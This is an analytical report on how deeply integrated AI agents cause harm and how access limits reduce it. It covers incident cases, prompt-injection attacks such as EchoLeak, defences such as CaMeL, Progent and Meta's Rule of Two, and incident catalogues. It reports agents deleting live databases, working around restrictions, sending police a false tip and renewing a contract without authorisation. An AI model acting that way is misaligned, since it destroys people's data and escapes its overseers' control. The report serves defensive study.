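Many engineers have more access than they need, and most of the excess does no harm because they never use it. An engineer who has worked on a system for years knows which parts customers depend on, and may hesitate before a drastic step because they know who will have to repair the damage. An agent given the same permissions does not automatically have this knowledge or caution, so access that was tolerable for the engineer can be dangerous for the agent to have.

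This is a reason to apply least privilege to the agent and its current task, not only to the person who started it. An engineer may need to delete an environment a few times a year, but an agent fixing a fault in a cost report probably does not need permission to do so. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point similarly recommends in ITPro's article that each agent have its own account, minimal permissions and audit trail.

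Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand, but an engineer may have been less likely to do so. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the firm CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in code written by AI as in code written by people. This is only weak evidence against Amazon's position, because CodeRabbit sells code reviews and a flaw in a proposed change is very different from a deleted system. A better comparison would measure how often changes to live systems caused an interruption when made by Kiro and when made by unaided engineers with similar permissions.

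The Decoder argues that the new safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's claim that the problem was simply user error. This objection is not very strong. Peer review is a common remedy for human mistakes, and it would also catch an agent's bad plan, so adding it is consistent with both explanations.

Nolan also describes an accident in which the user accepted the blame. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's Claude Code. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish live resources from those that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course records. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent, and that by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish, he had removed checks that should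 have prevented the deletion.

"User error" fairly describes what Grigorev did, but it doesn't explain why a small mistake had such a large effect. If he had worked by hand, he might have noticed that the list of items to delete included his real database. The agent's access let his mistake do more damage, and the lack of a check made it less likely that anyone would stop it. A company that recorded only "user error" might respond with training, but a separate account for live systems would have prevented the deletion even if the user was careless.

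### Bad advice that engineers approved

At Meta, and in the retail incident as Amazon describes it, the agent could affect the live system only through a person. Both integrations were therefore shallow in terms of the agent's authority. The engineers could have rejected the advice, but they approved it and the error went through.

These engineers were in a worse position than the clerk who checks a draft ledger entry against the invoice. An engineer often asks for advice because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to check the advice against. They can judge whether the steps sound reasonable, but bad advice from a language model often sounds reasonable too. The engineer is formally an approval gate but lacks the information needed to catch bad advice.

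An engineer who opened the outdated wiki page might have noticed an old date or the name of a retired system. The agent's answer may have left out these clues to the page's age. Amazon has not published the answer, so this is a guess, but Sun and colleagues found a similar loss when a handoff between agents weakened a condition in the original policy. A link to the source, with its date, would let the engineer check the answer.

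Meta is right that a person could have given the same advice, since colleagues also misremember procedures and recommend methods that no longer work. That does not show whether the agent is more or less accurate than the average colleague. Two other differences may matter more than accuracy. A colleague can say they are unsure or suggest asking the data's owner, whereas a model may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. An agent that answers questions for thousands of engineers can also give many of them the same wrong answer before anyone corrects it.

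Review sometimes works. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice-president for AI, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. It might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the live database, but the company did not deploy it. Cases like this rarely become news, so the published accidents make reviewers look worse than they are. But an anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so heavily that they stopped reviewing the code at all.

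The sign-off rule that Amazon denies would help only if the senior engineer knew something the junior one did not. A senior engineer who remembered that a procedure had changed could catch outdated advice from an old wiki page. A senior engineer who saw only the proposed steps, and had forty other requests waiting, would probably approve them too. A technical limit does not depend on what either engineer knows. If a change to data permissions applied to only 1% of the records for the first hour, a mistake like the one at Meta would expose far less data before someone noticed.

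### Outages from hurried patching, November 2026

Correct advice from AI can also overload an organisation. In November 2026 a series of outages hit American banks, airlines, technology companies and government agencies. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists a nationwide halt to flights, days without some Microsoft services, and the failure of an internal communications network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials said they had found no sign of a coordinated cyberattack.

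The leading explanation was that staff had been installing security patches faster than they could test them. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that advanced AI models were finding flaws so quickly that companies were racing to fix them before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA outage and the bank outages.

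The evidence for this is strongest for Bank of America, because its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed recent banking problems to security patching in response to AI (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). It is weaker for the NSA, which said that the trouble had started during scheduled routine maintenance, according to Prokerala's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). The same article notes that Warner called his assessment preliminary and did not establish a common cause.

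The fact-checking site Crosscheck is more sceptical in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026). It traced the claim about testimony to Congress to three anonymous sources in the Washington Sun, and found that official explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted them. Crosscheck published its verdict six days before Moynihan's statement was reported. His statement strengthens the patching explanation for banks but adds nothing about the grounded flights. Treating all the November outages as one event with one cause would be a mistake.

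The accidents caused by hurried patching did not require any agent to have access to a live system. Models found the flaws, and people decided how to fix them and installed the patches. The trouble came from having too many patches and too little time to test each one. Suppose a bank installs 50 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. It would have an outage about once every 20 months. If AI finds enough flaws to require 1,000 patches a month, the bank would have about one outage a month at the same failure rate, and about two if rushed testing doubles that rate.

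Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. This is much the same problem as at Meta, although here the recommendation to close the flaw may be entirely right, and the danger is that the patch will break those other systems.

Slowing down is also risky, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while its patch waits for testing. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. If that is right, the outages are a temporary side effect of making systems safer. A bank could limit the disruption by installing the most urgent patches first and trying each one on a small group of machines.

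### A false tip that went unnoticed

Some unintended actions are harder to notice than a bank outage, which is obvious within minutes, because they leave everything working. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal and that it had notified every agency involved.

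On 18 July, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a case.

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover this. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, 81 days after the submission. The police had been unaware of the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.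 The department said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

The agent had no special access to police systems and used a form open to anyone, so narrower permissions on the police side would not have helped. The spam label kept an investigator from wasting time on the tip, but it also made the recipient unlikely to notice and complain. Detection therefore depended on Anthropic, which was running the test and could examine what its model had done.

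Checking a sample of an agent's actions is a poor way to find a mistake like this. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of the agent's forms, the chance of seeing one particular false tip is 5%. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. If an agent should never submit a certain form to an outside organisation, blocking the submission is more reliable than auditing it weeks later.

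## Attackers who borrow an agent's access

The incidents at Replit, AWS and PocketOS were accidents. An attacker who wanted the same result would need the same access, which a deeply integrated agent already has.

### How an intruder gains an agent's reach

Besides using prompt injection, an intruder can steal the token the agent uses to log in, or take over an employee's computer and give the agent orders in that employee's name. Each method lets the intruder affect systems that previously only the agent could reach.

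*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* gives the example of a coding assistant that runs on company-wide credentials. An attacker who takes over one developer's account would normally get only that developer's files, but through the assistant they can ask for any of the company's source code. The assistant is working as designed, so there is no software flaw to fix.

Sharing an agent also gives attackers more accounts through which to reach its access. Suppose 200 employees use the assistant, and each has a 0.5% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of losing at least one account is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. An attacker who controls any one of the 200 accounts can use the assistant's wide access. The company can prevent this by having the assistant act with the permissions of whoever is asking, but staff then can't get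 answers that depend on files they can't open themselves.

An agent can affect systems that its own permissions don't cover. The same paper describes a coding agent that runs in an isolated environment but can start the company's release pipeline, the software that tests and installs new code. The pipeline holds credentials for live systems, so whoever controls the agent can affect those systems through the pipeline. An administrator who checked only the agent's account would not see this indirect access.

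OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security managers, therefore suggests asking for the worst result an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the accounts-payable assistant with no daily limit, the worst result is a loss of $5,000 times the number of payments it can make before somebody notices.

### EchoLeak, 2025

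Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw in Copilot, later known as EchoLeak, to Microsoft. An outsider could plant instructions in an email to an employee, and Copilot could then send the outsider private information. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to click on anything.

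Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack took a single email and got past several defences, including a Microsoft classifier meant to recognise planted instructions. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and fixed it without customers having to do anything. Microsoft also said that no attacker had exploited it, so EchoLeak is a demonstration on a real product with no documented harm.

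The programmer Simon Willison calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes similar attacks on about a dozen earlier products. The attack did not require Copilot to have permission to change any record. Copilot had deep access to data, and its answers provided a way to send that data out, even though a company might reasonably consider a read-only assistant shallowly integrated.

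### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

In August 2025, intruders stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, a chatbot that answers visitors on companies' websites. Its vendor, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift held a token that gave it access without a password.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that the intruders used stolen tokens between 8 and 18 August to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The intruders searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

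The intruders used the chatbot's access tokens and did not need to trick its language model. Any connected program with the same tokens would have exposed the same records, so the theft is evidence about the risk of standing access in general. It spread so widely because one vendor held tokens for many companies, which created a common-mode failure across organisations that otherwise had little to do with one another.

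The identity-management company Okta was also a target, but it lost no data from Salesforce. Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen token did not work from the intruders' machines. Similar organisations rarely face the same attack with different limits on access, which makes the comparison useful, but one company is limited evidence. OpenAI's guide recommends a different limit: credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task. Short-lived tokens would have helped Drift's customers only if the intruders could not also renew them.

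### The Binance theft, October 2026

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion in a hack on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarise the company's own investigation. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

The attack began in June, when a Binance engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool downloaded a malicious copy. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets that hold customers' money. In September they posed as a recruiter and persuaded another engineer to download a coding test containing malware, which Binance's security software did not detect.

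On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. The first transfers, worth almost $400 million, set off an alert, but the attackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin after that.

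Binance said it lost valuable time working out how to revoke access while the theft was under way. Knight Capital had the same problem in 2012, when it had no procedure for disconnecting from the market. By 3 November, Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance had much more time to intervene in the nine days before the theft than during it, but the attackers had hidden their traces and nobody knew they needed to intervene.

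Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, none of which required a language model: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to install software. Segal says security experts have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but have rarely asked what attackers could do with the AI a company already runs.

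The argument is persuasive about novelty, and Greig supports part of it by noting that the tactics resemble dozens of earlier attacks linked to North Korea. But it doesn't establish how much the tool mattered. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the wallet developers some other way. However, they used the tool at the step that turned an ordinary break-in into one that could reach the money. To judge the tool's contribution, an investigator would need to know what it was allowed to do and whether the engineer could have done the same without it.

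Segal also calls this the first large incident in which a company's own AI tools became part of the public record of an attack. The Drift theft nearly fits this description, but Drift belonged to a vendor, and the intruders used its tokens rather than the chatbot itself.

### Experiments that restrict what an agent can do

Researchers can't tell from these cases what would have happened if the agents had had less access, but they can test the effect of a restriction by giving an agent the same task and the same attack with and without it.

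Much of this work began on the test bed that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues described in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and a workplace chat service, with 97 tasks such as paying a bill described in a file. The researchers combined these tasks with an attacker's planted instructions to make 629 security tests. Each test records whether the agent did its user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

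One of the simplest defences tested has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, then removes the rest. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from roughly half of the tests to 7.5%. It worked well because many tasks only required reading, while the attacker wanted the agent to send or change something. It can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tool, which was true of 17% of the tests. For example, an assistant that needs the payment tool to pay a real invoice still has it when it reads a false one.

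CaMeL deals with this by controlling where information may go. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues split the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts values, such as an amount or a date, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every action.

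Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the paper supplier's invoice. The first model writes the steps, so nothing in the invoice can add another one. If the invoice contains a new bank account number, the software records that the number came from outside, and a policy can block payment to any account that is not in the company's records.

With CaMeL, agents completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a provable guarantee of security, compared with 84% for agents with no defence. The guarantee covers only what the policies forbid. An attacker who can't redirect a payment may still make a summary misleading, because the summary must draw on the untrusted text.

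Whether CaMeL's shallower access is worth the seven-point drop in completed tasks depends on how much a successful attack would cost. Suppose a company gives its agent 1,000 tasks, and staff spend $5 of their time on each of the 70 that the agent can no longer do. CaMeL then costs $350. If one task in 1,000 carries an attack, and half of those attacks would otherwise succeed, the company avoids half a successful attack on average. CaMeL therefore pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than $700. The decision would be easy for an agent that makes payments and harder for one that books meeting rooms. This estimate leaves out computing costs, which CaMeL also increases.

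*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts each action an agent takes without changing the agent itself. It provides a language for writing rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. A rule might allow transfers only to listed recipients. Software checks every action against the rules, and a blocked agent can look for another way to do its task. In the first version of the paper, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%, and a later version reports 0%. The agents remained about as useful as before.

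Progent therefore seems to improve security with almost no drawbacks, but somebody has to write the rules. That is easier for a test bed whose tools and tasks are known in advance than for a finance department where exceptions turn up every week. Shi and colleagues also had language models write the rules, with good results. But a model can write a rule that is too strict or too loose, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an unusual invoice arrives.

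In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, the small experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.1, tested two restrictions besides removing secret keys and filtering out planted instructions. Each row of the table covers ten runs before the change and ten after.

| Change | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove tools the task does not need | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 | 36 seconds longer |
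| Remove secret keys from the agent's settings | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | 23 seconds longer |
| Check scripts against a policy before running them | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | 208 seconds shorter |
| Filter planted instructions out of files | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 | 54 minutes longer |

Only the three changes that limited what the agent could use or run stopped all the unsafe behaviour. The filter was also by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying when it could not read the filtered text. Only removing tools reduced the number of completed tasks, and the difference of one run in ten could easily be chance.

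Ten clean runs don't prove that an agent is safe either. An agent that still misbehaved in 26% of runs would get through ten without a fault about 5% of the time. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.1, and a newer model may resist planted instructions better. That would reduce the benefit of restrictions, but removing a key would still protect the company when the model failed.

Most of these tests use attacks that the researchers wrote in advance, but a real attacker can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Those defences relied on special instructions, extra training or filters. Limits on access should hold up better, since an attacker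 can't get an agent to use a permission it doesn't have. But an attacker can still look for harmful actions that the limits allow.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these ideas into a rule that a developer can apply before building anything. Meta published it in October 2025 and credits Willison's lethal trifecta as one inspiration. It considers three properties of an agent:

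- The agent processes untrustworthy input, such as email from strangers.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session (a stretch of work that shares a context). If it needs all three, it should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta intends this limit to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

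For planted instructions to do harm, an agent has to read them, have access to something valuable, and be able to do something with it. The rule blocks the attack by removing at least one of these conditions. Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping it away from the real inbox, or by having the user approve each message before it goes out.

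Kim and colleagues include similar properties among seven design choices that affect an agent's security. Memory is another, and it complicates a rule that applies to one session at a time. An agent with lasting memory could read a planted instruction on Monday, save it in its notes, and act on it on Friday in a session that involves no outside text. To follow the rule properly, a developer would have to treat those notes as untrustworthy too.

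### The rule in accounts payable

Invoices come from outside the company, so almost everything an accounts-payable assistant does starts with untrustworthy input. The table applies the rule to jobs a finance department might want the assistant to do.

| Job | Untrustworthy input | Private access | Can act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an entry from a pasted invoice | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
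| Read the mailbox and ledger, then propose an entry | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Pay emailed invoices up to $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |
| Reply to suppliers who ask about a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |
| Pay rent from a schedule that staff entered | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Request paper prices through suppliers' websites | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

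The rule allows the two shallower versions of the assistant and stops the third from working unattended. It also restricts some jobs that look harmless, such as replying to a supplier. The reply moves no money, but an attacker might get an assistant that can see the ledger to tell one supplier what another charges.

EchoLeak is a reason to be careful with the second row. Copilot's answers could carry data out, even though answering questions doesn't sound like communicating with the outside. The company would have to ensure that nothing in the assistant's proposed entry can contact another server when the clerk opens it.

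If the assistant handles 800 small invoices a month and a clerk needs two minutes to check each payment, approval takes almost 27 hours of work, which may be most of what the company hoped to save. Meta accepts "another reliable means of validation", so the company could have ordinary software compare the amount with the purchase order and the bank account with the supplier's record. If 90% of invoices match, the clerk would check only the other 80, which takes under three hours.

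The company decides whether that software is reliable enough. It would stop a payment to a stranger's account, but unless it also checked the delivery records, it would not stop a payment to a real supplier that billed for goods that never arrived. Kim and colleagues distinguish planted instructions from false data, such as a wrong value in a payment. A false invoice can do harm without giving the assistant any instructions.

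The linked arrangement is harder to classify because the treasury agent reads only the company's own ledger, but that ledger can contain untrustworthy input. If the payables assistant copies a supplier's note into the ledger, the supplier's words reach treasury under the assistant's name. Meta suggests filtering an agent's data by author, which works here only if the company counts the supplier as the note's author. A form with only number fields would remove the problem because it couldn't hold a written instruction.

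Meta also warns that a person may approve a request without reading it. The agent then has all three properties without real review, even though the organisation is formally following the rule.

### Failures with no attacker

An agent that satisfies Meta's Rule of Two can still do a great deal of damage by mistake. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is a coding agent that changes live systems with little human intervention, as long as it reads only trusted material. Filtering input would not have stopped the agents at Replit and PocketOS, which deleted live databases without anyone planting instructions for them. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive permissions, and that developers still need to apply least privilege.

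Removing private access doesn't prevent mistakes either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it was reading unfamiliar web pages and filling in public forms, which the rule allows without approval.

OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so a rule about recipients and amounts would let the payment through, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task it was given and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

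AgentDojo's security tests count only the harm that an attacker asked for, so they would miss a failure like this. An agent that mistakenly paid the wrong supplier would lose money and fail the user's task, but AgentDojo would record the same failed task for an agent that did nothing. CaMeL and Progent's results on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence of how many accidents those systems would prevent. A better test would leave out the attacker, give the agent a task with two similarly named suppliers or a mismatched credential, and record what the agent changed with and without the restriction.

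Some restrictions would probably do well on such a test. A token that can't delete live storage protects the database both from a thief and from an agent that misunderstands its task. The bank-account check that would catch the paper and paint mix-up would also stop a criminal who sends a false invoice in the paper supplier's name. A company that counted only the attacks it prevented would undervalue both restrictions, because they also prevent mistakes.

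## What incident catalogues can and cannot show

Several research groups have collected hundreds of public incidents and counted their common features. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes one such catalogue of 487 events that became public between 2022 and September 2026.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. To enter the registry, an event needed a source they could open and a quotation confirming it. One person made or settled the labels, and a second, who could already see them, checked every record. This check would catch slips, but it doesn't measure how often two people would label the same event differently. A quotation proves only that somebody reported an event, not that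 the report was right.

The researchers separated realized harm from demonstrated flaws. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm, while EchoLeak counts as a demonstrated flaw because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
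| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 92 failures with no attacker, 87 did real harm. This doesn't mean that 95% of agents' mistakes do harm, because a mistake that a clerk corrects the same morning rarely becomes public.

The records establish that such failures happen, which helps in judging safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker plants an instruction, so InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, would not detect an agent deleting a database by mistake.

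### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues kept the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. They sorted these into four groups by how independently the agent acted during the event. An assistant responds to a user, and an approval-gated agent needs consent for an important step. A semi-autonomous agent takes several important steps within a task set by a user, and a fully autonomous agent acts with no person checking. The share of records with realized harm was 8% for both assistants and approval-gated agents, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous agents.

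The table splits the same records by how they became public, which may explain the apparent link between agents' autonomy and harm. Each cell gives the number of records with realized harm out of the total.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
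| Flaw reported to the vendor | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

At every level of autonomy, most attacks and accidents caused harm, and almost none of the reported flaws and demonstrations did. Attacks and accidents make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated agents, 31% for semi-autonomous agents and 56% for fully autonomous ones. The share of records with harm follows a similar pattern. If researchers had published half as many flaws in assistants, about 15% of assistant records would have involved harm instead of 8%, even though assistants would have been no more dangerous.

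Statisticians can use direct standardisation to remove the effect of a changing mix of record types. They take each group's rate of harm for each type and calculate what the group's overall rate would be if every group had the same mix.

Suppose a catalogue has 100 records about supervised agents, made up of 10 accidents and 90 demonstrations. It has another 100 about autonomous agents, made up of 60 accidents and 40 demonstrations. In both groups, 90% of the accidents did harm and none of the demonstrations did. The raw share with harm is 9% for supervised agents and 54% for autonomous ones. Across the whole catalogue, 35% of records are accidents. With that mix, both groups have the same adjusted share:

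0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 0% = 31.5%

Kumar and colleagues made this adjustment for the full catalogue of 487 records. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the same order of autonomy, so they no longer rise steadily. Unlike the earlier figures, these include 151 records that the main group leaves out. Of those records, 44 are about physical machines that don't use generative AI, and 43 of the 44 involved harm.

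The same method can be applied to the cells in the table to compare the levels like for like. If each level is given the overall mix of the 336 records, the shares are 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. Fully autonomous agents still have the highest share, but two records account for about six of their 32 percentage points. The figure for approval-gated agents relies on only two real events.

The adjustment doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, the catalogue should contain more accident records about them, and standardisation would remove that difference along with the effect of researchers' choices. Kumar and colleagues accordingly say the adjustment is not causal.

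Sometimes very few people make those choices. One independent security site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding them would raise the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

### What the registry omits about depth

An agent's autonomy is also a poor measure of how deeply it is integrated. The registry classifies EchoLeak as involving an assistant, although that assistant, Copilot, could read a company's emails and documents. It classifies a bot that published social media posts as fully autonomous, although posting requires little access to an organisation's systems.

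The registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but the entry is "unknown" for all 487 records. Sources report an agent's authority, the reversibility of its actions and the money lost too rarely for analysis. In 390 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked. The registry therefore can't measure depth, and it provides little evidence about reach, the chance of stopping a fault or the share of damage that people recovered.

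One comparison in the full catalogue comes closer to measuring the effect of depth. Harm occurred in 31 of the 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output (86%), but in only 124 of the 380 in which the agent itself acted (33%). The lower rate for deeper integration is not evidence that advice is more dangerous than action, because bad advice that everyone ignored seldom enters a catalogue, while the records of agents acting include many demonstrations by researchers.

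Kumar and colleagues work for the software company Anaconda, which sells agent-security products, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security firm that publishes the registry. A seller of security products benefits if agents look dangerous, and the researchers decided which events to include and how to label them. Their published analysis is more cautious than that incentive would suggest. The public website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), also includes the warning that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." However, Enkrypt AI invites regulators and insurers to use the site to look up which events caused harm at which levels of autonomy, and anyone who does so without adjusting for the mix may repeat the mistake.

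### Failures between people and agents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, built a taxonomy that is more directly about oversight. They classified 695 incidents by what went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

The study started with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. A search for 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the title produced 950 candidates after duplicates were removed. The study then excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and people.

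A check of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had left out found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or a quarter of all those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of categories may be fairly complete even though the counts are not.

The researchers define agents broadly. The 695 incidents include companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, so some have nothing to do with an organisation's work. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, where a person took part in each step, and high in the other 242, where the agent led and people delegated, approved or watched. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred at each level of autonomy, and an incident can involve several kinds.

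| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share at low autonomy | Share at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with AI, or in what role | 88 | 14% | 10% |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 41% | 17% |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 4% | 8% |
| People can't easily pause or constrain it | 81 | 10% | 15% |
| The agent goes beyond the request | 261 | 38% | 38% |
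| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 25% | 16% |
| People see a failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | 1% | 22% |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 6% | 7% |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 42 | 5% | 8% |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 9% | 5% |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 4% | 12% |
| People become unhealthily dependent on it | 54 | 11% | 2% |

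The largest relative difference is in failures that people saw but had no time to stop, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. This supports the idea that oversight fails when agents act faster than people can respond. But part of the difference follows from the definitions, because a high-autonomy agent acts between the points where a person is involved. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so the products differ as well as the level of autonomy.

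Unnoticed errors made up a larger share of the low-autonomy incidents. In one, a Deloitte report for the Australian government contained invented references, which an academic found only after publication. People had put the AI system's output into the report, as in a shallow integration, but missed the errors.

All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails but not whether it fails. The incidents don't support the second half of that claim, because all 12 kinds could appear at both levels even if highly autonomous agents failed ten times as often per task. The researchers say their counts don't measure how common each failure is in use.

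### How inclusion rules change the answer

The share of harmful incidents with no attacker depends heavily on a catalogue's rules for inclusion. A third catalogue, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), contains 199 incidents, selected because an agent's own choice of action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In Kumar and colleagues' main group, 34 of the 81 records with realized harm (42%) had no attacker.

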